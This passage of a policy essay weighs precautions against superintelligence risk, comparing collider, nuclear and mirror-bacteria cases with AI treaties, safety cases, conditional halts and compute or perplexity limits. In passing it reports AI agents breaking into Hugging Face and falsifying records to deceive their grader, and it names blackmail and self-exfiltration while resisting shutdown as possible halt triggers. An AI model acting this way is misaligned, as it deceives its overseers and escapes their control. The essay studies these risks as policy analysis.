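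The case for RHIC contained an error. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence that such disasters are rare than it seems. Nobody is left to observe a destroyed planet, so all observers would find their own planet intact even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the calculation and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the correction didn't change the decision.

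The same doubt applies to the LHC. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the CERN reviewers, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but the chance that the safety argument was flawed matters far more than that figure. If people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the LHC, the chance of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below about 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified a figure that low. They called for a wider review but expected, correctly, that CERN would not wait for one.

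That figure seems easier to justify than Ord and colleagues allow. A flaw in a safety argument does not create a danger. For a black hole to destroy the Earth, speculative theories of extra dimensions would have to be right, the theory that black holes evaporate would have to be wrong, and the hole would have to be able to grow quickly. If each of these had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the combined probability would be 0.1%, and most physicists would put at least the chance that the evaporation theory is wrong far lower. Ord and colleagues also praise using several independent arguments, since one can hold when another fails.

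The LHC has been colliding particles at high energies since 2010 without harming anyone. This is poor evidence that the decision to run it was right, because a gamble with a one in a thousand chance of disaster would almost certainly have turned out the same way.

### Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The disputed claim was that other reactors also carried a substantial risk of a serious accident. Unlike the other claims in this section, it had precedents, at Chernobyl in 1986 and now at Fukushima. But estimates of the risk varied widely. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 US report that put the chance of an accident like the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island between one in 250 and one in 25,000 per reactor per year.

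Before the Fukushima accident, Japan got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power. Within 14 months it got none, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used the price rise as a natural experiment, because households had not caused it. They found that people used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather.

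A research brief by Neidell and colleagues (2020) compares deaths from higher electricity prices after the Fukushima nuclear accident with deaths from the accident itself. No deaths had been directly attributed to radiation, though projections put the eventual total at 130. The evacuation had killed an estimated 1,232 people. If the results hold for the whole country, higher electricity prices probably killed more people in four years than the evacuation did.

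The evacuation was itself a precaution, and it accounts for about nine-tenths of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to the accident. It also prevented some exposure to radiation, so the figures don't show that everyone should have stayed. A more serious problem with the comparison is that closing the other reactors could not undo the accident at Fukushima. The deaths from higher electricity prices should instead be compared with those from accidents that the closures might have prevented. Counting deaths alone, a shutdown that led to about 1,360 deaths in four years was worthwhile only if it prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima about once every four years. Even someone who expects reactors to fail fairly often would find that hard to believe.

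Deaths are only part of the harm from an accident, however. Fukushima also emptied whole towns for years. The study's result also depends on applying an estimate from part of Japan to the whole country. And the government could have closed the reactors and subsidised heating for people at risk, which might have prevented many of the deaths from cold. A December 2022 revision renamed the study *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, dropping the earlier title's verdict on the precautionary principle.

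Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, estimates the effect using hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and pollution from the extra coal killed people. The 2019 working paper estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. It estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year (Washington Examiner, *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*). The version published in 2022 lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

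Even the lower figures are large. If a major accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, the closures were worthwhile only if they removed a yearly risk of 0.6% to 1.6%. The 1975 American estimates would imply a yearly risk of 0.04% to 4% for ten reactors, but those estimates are for an accident like Three Mile Island, which did far less damage. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to overestimate the danger greatly to think the closures worth their cost. The main reply is that the deaths came from coal, and that a government that had replaced the reactors with wind power would have avoided most of them. Hansen and Tickner add that debates about nuclear power often leave out radioactive waste. They also deny that fear alone stopped construction in the United States, where utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants more than three years before Three Mile Island.

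The European Environment Agency warned in 2001 that the costs of prevention are usually easy to see, while the harm from inaction is vague and comes later. After the Fukushima accident, the harm from prevention was harder to see. The accident was shown on television, but economists took years to estimate how many people had died from coal smoke and cold because reactors were shut down, and the individual victims cannot be identified.

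### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things on Earth build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. Some synthetic biologists hoped to build one, partly to learn how life works and partly because mirror molecules are hard for the body's enzymes to break down and so could serve as long-lasting drugs.

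Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria, and for that reason they could spread in the wild and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses that keep natural bacteria in check could not infect it. Kate Adamala, a chemist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell, but she gave up the project after discussing the dangers with specialists in other fields, including immunology and ecology. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support attempts.

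No mirror bacterium exists, so the evidence comes from biological theory and from experiments on individual mirror molecules. One uncertainty is how well a mirror bacterium would grow outside a laboratory, where many nutrients have the wrong handedness for it, and nobody can safely release one to find out.

The precaution required unusually little sacrifice. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, no industry depended on it, and they did not ask anyone to stop making mirror molecules for medicine. Critics replied that it was too early to restrict research over such a distant danger. It is also hard to say where the forbidden work begins, because a mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machinery that makes proteins, would help produce drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

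In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Neither that recommendation nor the scientists' appeal is binding, so both depend on laboratories and their funders to hold back voluntarily. As of 2026, it is too early to judge the result. If the restraint lasts, nobody may ever find out whether mirror bacteria would have been deadly, and people may eventually count the warning as a false alarm.

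### Comparing the cases with AI

| Precaution | Cost | Can people reverse it? | Could evidence arrive in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccinating against swine flu | $135 million and perhaps 14 to 45 deaths | They can store or discard vaccine, but not take back an injection | Partly, unless the virus spread faster than people could be vaccinated |
| Leaving a collider switched off | Years of lost physics | Yes | Yes, from cosmic rays and old stars |
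| Closing nuclear plants | Probably hundreds of deaths a year in each country | Slowly, and not the deaths | Partly, from inspections and rare accidents |
| Not building mirror bacteria | A few research projects so far | Yes | Partly, from mirror molecules |

These cases can't show how likely H is for AI. Viruses, reactors and colliders work in such different ways that even an unbiased count of past alarms would be weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want. It is a mistake to dismiss the danger because swine flu never came, or to believe in it because asbestos turned out to be deadly.

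The collider case shows what good reassurance looks like, and AI has nothing comparable. The kind of collision people feared had already happened many times in nature, and anyone could check the results. The closest equivalent for AI, the arrival of human beings among less intelligent species, happened only once.

Mirror bacteria are the closest parallel to superintelligence. They don't exist yet, a release might be irreversible, and some of the people who warned about them had wanted to build them. The case shows that scientists can agree to stop before anything has gone wrong, which weakens the claim that people respond only to disasters. But the scientists who gave up their projects had come to accept the argument, and nobody was selling mirror bacteria yet. A ban on superintelligence would impose much larger losses on companies and users, many of whom reject H.

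Opponents of a ban can draw more support from the nuclear closures. If safe AI would speed up medical research, a ban would cause deaths, and as with coal smoke, no one could identify the victims. But opponents still have to compare those deaths with the risk that the ban would remove. Neidell and colleagues made that comparison using an accident that had already happened, but for AI there is no past accident to use.

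The swine flu programme suggests how people who disagree about H could proceed. In 1976 the government had to order the vaccine at once but could have waited before using it. With AI, governments could likewise prepare the means to halt dangerous training before deciding whether to do so, and say beforehand which test results or incidents would lead them to act. Doubters could accept the preparation as a modest expense. Believers would object, as Sencer's staff did to a stockpile, that by the time the evidence arrives it may be too late to use what has been prepared. Whether they are right depends on how quickly AI could go from showing clear signs of danger to being beyond control, and none of these cases provides evidence about that.

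## Proposed AI measures and what each one assumes

Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed several precautions, including preparing to halt AI training. A decision-maker has to think H fairly likely to support a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Less drastic restrictions on training and release can make sense to someone who doubts H without dismissing it, and a decision-maker who only wants companies to report accidents needs no opinion about H.

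### A treaty to stop large-scale training

The most detailed plan for a ban is MIRI's treaty draft of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced it everywhere. Inspectors can't measure how close a system is to superintelligence, so the treaty limits something they can measure, the number of arithmetical operations that go into training a model:

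- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², developers may do as they like.

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using it but could not train another model at that scale.

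To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors into data centres. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need roughly two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so small hidden clusters would be of little use for large-scale training.

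The treaty would also restrict research, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, training that took 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began would take 10²² a little over four years later, few enough to need no approval. The treaty would therefore ban research on more efficient ways to train general AI, and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research.

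Recent disclosures make this part of the plan look more necessary. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). So some of the best models in the world were within a factor of 100 of the treaty's limit, and four years of uninterrupted research could close that gap.

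The restrictions would last until alignment researchers had a several-year record of solving problems and agreed that their methods worked. Governments would also need controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the AI. The drafters expect this could take decades. They concede that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the danger, but they don't want to rely on it.

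In principle, governments could reverse the ban at any time and the chips would still exist, but no one could recover the lost years. Researchers could also gather only some of the evidence needed about H during the ban. They could study how goals form in existing models, but not whether their methods still worked on more powerful ones.

The drafters think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify these measures, because the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. But reactor safety rules usually let reactors run, while a ban means giving up the technology. In an earlier example, where safe superintelligence would bring benefits a tenth as large as L, a ban was justified only if P(H) was above about 12%, which meant an 11% chance of extinction. On those figures, a 10% chance is slightly too low to justify a ban, though it is more than enough if the benefits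 are small.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people have signed since October 2025, is less detailed and requires less belief in H. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Someone who thinks H is probably false can still sign it if they want developers to wait for that consensus.

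If scientists remain as divided about H as they are now, they won't reach the consensus that the Statement requires for lifting the prohibition, and a temporary ban will become permanent without anyone having decided that it should. Supporters can reply that consensus doesn't mean unanimity, and that legislators could repeal the ban without it. But the Statement doesn't define how much agreement is enough, and the two sides would probably disagree about that after twenty years of prohibition.

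### The exchange in *Persuasion*

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (*Persuasion*, June 2026) that governments could enforce the ban because advanced AI depends on a large and traceable industry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Data centres can use as much power as a small city, and the Federation of American Scientists has mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from free satellite images. Miotti warns that within a few years better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible.

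He is encouraged that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the world survived. If H is true, the world might not survive a single country's superintelligence, so a ban would have to work much better than that treaty has.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, replied in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He mainly objects that a ban has no clear target, because no test separates superintelligent systems from present ones, or dangerous research from harmless research. The only effective ban, he argues, would stop all the research and take today's leading models off the market. He adds that satellites can't distinguish a data centre that trains AI from one that streams films or processes online orders.

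The treaty draft addresses both points, but with drawbacks. It replaces the missing test with a count of operations, and so forbids many models that are nowhere near superintelligence. It also puts inspectors inside the buildings rather than relying on satellite images alone, which makes the regime more intrusive than Miotti's essay suggests.

Kaplan also objects that a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice benefits. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and he expects self-driving vehicles to reduce the toll by 80 to 90%, which would save at least 800,000 lives a year. The ban need not prevent this, because the draft explicitly exempts self-driving cars and other AI built for a single purpose. The losses would come from general systems that don't exist yet, and estimates of their benefits range from faster research (Kaplan) to thousand-year lives (Bostrom).

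Kaplan also rejects H outright. He writes that computers have no goals except the ones people give them, and that a superintelligence would wait for instructions. He cites as evidence the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, saying they finished their assigned task and "dutifully reported" the results. He wrote this the day after the story appeared. Investigators later found that agents had falsified records to deceive their grader, so the example now counts against his claim.

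### Dangers of the ban itself

A ban would give a few governments a lot of power. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council running the treaty, and their officials would track researchers and supervise computing. The drafters admit that governments could abuse this power, but think the present course is worse, because the people controlling an obedient superintelligence, who they guess would number between one and ten, might gain power that nobody else could match.

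That reply works best if H is false, because the fear of a small group ruling through AI assumes that somebody can control it, and a superintelligence with its own goals would obey nobody. Someone who expects alignment to succeed could still support a halt because they don't trust the people who would own the AI. But the reply has no force for those who, like Pinker, doubt that superintelligence is coming, since to them the surveillance would do harm without any benefit.

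Enforcement could also lead to war. Under the treaty, the coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that tried to build superintelligence, and could then disrupt the work by other means. The countries most likely to break the rules are those whose leaders doubt H, since leaders who believed it would fear their own project. The coalition would therefore be threatening force for a reason those leaders thought was false. A country with large stocks of chips might also finish quickly, leaving others little time to negotiate. The drafters foresee that leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project run and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

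A national ban would avoid most of these dangers but achieve much less. The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Making developers show that a system is safe

Developers can instead keep building if they first show that each system is safe. In aviation and nuclear power, they often do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any developer continues an advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict from earlier models.

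OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) applies this approach to three stages. Researchers first keep a new model in an isolated environment. When employees start to use the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. The company then adds protections against misuse before the public gets access. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

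These measures are far less burdensome than a ban. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes part of the burden, and reviews can also delay products. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent at its tasks but needed better protection against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a company withholds a model by mistake, it can reverse the decision within weeks. The testing also produces evidence about real models, which a ban would mostly prevent.

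The standard of proof determines how much of H a decision-maker must accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that companies should train a model only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called every level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, this rejection of any risk would forbid all advanced training, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. To allow any, regulators would have to choose a limit above zero.

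Setting a risk limit doesn't settle the disagreement about H. Suppose regulators allow a system if its chance of causing extinction is below one in 10,000, and a developer presents a safety case that has a 1% chance of being flawed. Assume the system is safe if the safety case is sound. A reviewer who gives H a probability of 0.5 puts the chance of extinction at 45% if the safety case is flawed, so the overall risk is 0.45% and the system fails. A reviewer who gives H a probability of 0.001 puts the overall risk at about one in 110,000, so the same system passes. The developer has the burden of proof in both calculations, but the result depends on which reviewer the government appoints.

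The most serious practical objection is that the developer decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders lose money if they hold a system back. The usual remedy is outside review, which OpenAI has come to support. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a statement by the company's head of global affairs, endorses two California bills, one to designate independent organisations that assess AI risks and another to set rules for AI auditors. Independent reviewers would have less reason to be lenient, but they would still have to predict a stronger system's behaviour from tests on a weaker one.

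### Agreeing in advance when to halt

Under a conditional commitment, developers or governments decide now what they will do if a particular event occurs. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the basic form, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, names the safeguards each one requires, and is ready to pause if those safeguards aren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common element of such company policies.

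People who disagree about H can sign the same agreement because they also disagree about how likely the condition is to be met. A doubter who expects alignment to go well expects the halt never to happen, and so expects to give up almost nothing by promising it, while a believer expects the condition to be met and the promise to matter.

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its own models. At "High", the company may not release a model until it has added enough safeguards, and at "Critical", it needs safeguards even to continue development. In summer 2026, OpenAI judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a Critical risk because of its hacking skills. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, as the framework had committed it to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September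 after further tests.

So a company did stop because of a rule it had written earlier, although the July break-in had also made security more urgent. OpenAI then began rewriting the rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Updating it was reasonable, but a rule is a weak commitment if the company can change its conditions whenever they apply.

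OpenAI next paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got limited access to the internet. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it set no public test for that confidence. After the swine flu programme, Neustadt and Fineberg advised saying beforehand what evidence would change the plan, and that applies to restarting as much as to stopping.

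Anthropic didn't pause in August. According to The Next Web, it pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its own safeguards held. It may have been right, but when each company chooses its own conditions, the careful ones fall behind. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost". A pause by one company also removes little of the danger, because the others keep going.

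On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, therefore proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they argue for continuing to build smarter AI within these limits. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A doubter could accept that condition more easily than one about hostile goals, because monitoring a powerful system makes sense even if one expects it to be friendly.

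The proposal is still an outline. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

MIRI has a deeper objection to waiting for a trigger. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities, so developers might train one before anything sets off the halt. Governments would then have to control the use of that system as well as the training of new ones, and they would have more chips to find, perhaps some in secret facilities. Supporters of conditional halts can reply by setting the trigger well below the level they fear and by counting chips now. These steps help only if there is some warning before dangerous abilities appear, and lowering the trigger brings the agreement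 closer to the ban that doubters refused.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Agreed limits need a measure that companies can't easily manipulate. OpenAI prefers perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Researchers take the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

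loss = −average of log(probability of the actual next piece).

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These must be values of the loss, since perplexity can't be below 1. If they are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the next piece of text rose from about 37% to 45%. That small improvement accompanied the progress from fluent conversation to new results in mathematics.

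Jared Kaplan (2026), Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on common measures, but argued that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would miss much of what makes models capable. (He is not the Kaplan who wrote in *Persuasion*.) Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

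A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning. This would be a bad outcome for anyone worried about H, because they most expect unintended goals to come from training that rewards success at tasks. Companies could also develop better training methods while they waited, and then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the criticism doesn't defeat his proposal. Perplexity also has an advantage over the treaty's count of operations. A researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that much recent progress has come from using computing more efficiently, which a limit on computing alone doesn't account for. A combined rule could require a halt when any of several measures, including a score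 for capability after all training, passed its limit. That rule would be harder to game but would cause more false alarms.

### A ban and a conditional halt compared

The break-even rule can show when each approach is better. The inputs here are illustrative:

- If H is true, the chance of catastrophe is 90%. If H is false, there is none.
- A ban halves the danger and costs 5% of L, counting enforcement, lost benefits and the chance of war.
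- A conditional halt needs preparations, such as chip monitoring, that cost 0.01% of L.
- The trigger goes off with a probability of 60% if H is true and 10% if H is false. Governments then impose the same ban at the same cost.

The ban prevents an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 × p, or 0.45p. Its net value, as a share of L, is

0.45p − 0.05,

so it breaks even when p is about 11%. The conditional halt prevents only 60% as much, or 0.27p. It always costs 0.0001 for the preparations, plus 0.05 whenever the trigger goes off, which has a probability of 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p). Its net value is

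0.245p − 0.0051,

and it breaks even at about 2.1%. The ban becomes the better of the two when p is above about 22%.

All of this assumes that a halt works as well after the trigger as it would now. If the MIRI drafters are right that delay makes a halt harder, it might remove only a quarter of the danger instead of half. The results are then:

| Probability of H | Ban now | Conditional halt, equally effective | Conditional halt, half as effective |
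| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | −5.0% of L | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| 5% | −2.8% | +0.7% | +0.04% |
| 20% | +4.0% | +4.4% | +1.7% |
| 50% | +17.5% | +11.7% | +5.0% |

If late halts are half as effective, the ban is better whenever p is above about 13%. Two people who both put H at 20% could therefore disagree about the ban solely because one expects a later halt to work and the other doesn't.

The believer at 50% should prefer an immediate ban, but should accept the conditional halt if a ban is politically impossible. The doubter at 0.1% should reject both, and should reject the conditional halt almost entirely because of false alarms. A 10% chance of imposing a needless ban costs 0.5% of L, while the preparations cost only 0.01% of L. If the trigger had less than about a 0.3% chance of going off when H is false, even the doubter should accept the conditional halt. Advocates who want a broad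 coalition would do better to work on triggers that rarely misfire than to argue about how terrible extinction would be.

A trigger that rarely gives false alarms is hard to design. A model attempting blackmail in a test would be a poor trigger, because many people who doubted H would also have expected some model to do that. A model secretly copying itself out of a company and resisting attempts to shut it down, without being told to do either, would be a much better trigger, but it might come too late.

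### Measures worth taking even if H is false

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend what they call robust policies, which would be useful across a wide range of possible futures. These include protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of accidents, building expertise inside governments, and helping people who defend computer systems to use AI. They want society to be resilient, meaning able to absorb failures it didn't predict. People can support these policies without accepting any part of H, so the policies also avoid most of the problem of imposing disputed beliefs on citizens.

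Companies now propose some of the same measures. According to Lehane, OpenAI wants developers to have a legal duty to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common protocols for reporting incidents across countries. Reporting costs little, legislators can easily change the rules, and it produces the records both sides need to learn how often models misbehave. The main weakness is that companies may not notice their worst incidents, or may define them narrowly. Whistleblower protection and outside inspections would reduce that problem.

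Spending on computer security would also be useful even if every AI turned out to be friendly, because human criminals exploit the same flaws a hostile AI would. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to make developers, hosting companies and users secure the systems they control before defenders lose the temporary advantage AI gives them.

Outside audits should soon test whether such measures work in practice. AI companies signed voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies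 may have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check. An auditor could find badly protected models, untested safeguards or unreported incidents, all of which matter whether or not H is true.

If H is true, these measures almost certainly aren't enough by themselves. Suppose they remove 5% of the danger. For someone who puts H at 0.5, they lower the chance of catastrophe from 45% to about 43%, which is valuable but leaves nearly all of the danger. The doubter who puts H at 0.001 can reasonably stop at these measures, which on that estimate are worth 0.0045% of L, or about $450 per person at $10 million a life, in addition to their benefits against ordinary crime and accidents.

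The 5% is a guess, and much depends on what people do with the information. Better security might delay a hostile system without changing its goals, and a company may be free to ignore an auditor's report. Reports and audits would do far more good if a government had already agreed to halt training in response to certain findings. Believers therefore have a reason to support the robust policies as the foundation for a conditional halt, and doubters can support them without promising to go further.

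The two groups will still disagree on some details. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of rules that restrict advanced models to a few companies, because they worry that a failure at one of them would then affect everyone. MIRI's drafters want fewer places where anyone can train powerful AI, because a halt could fail at any of them.
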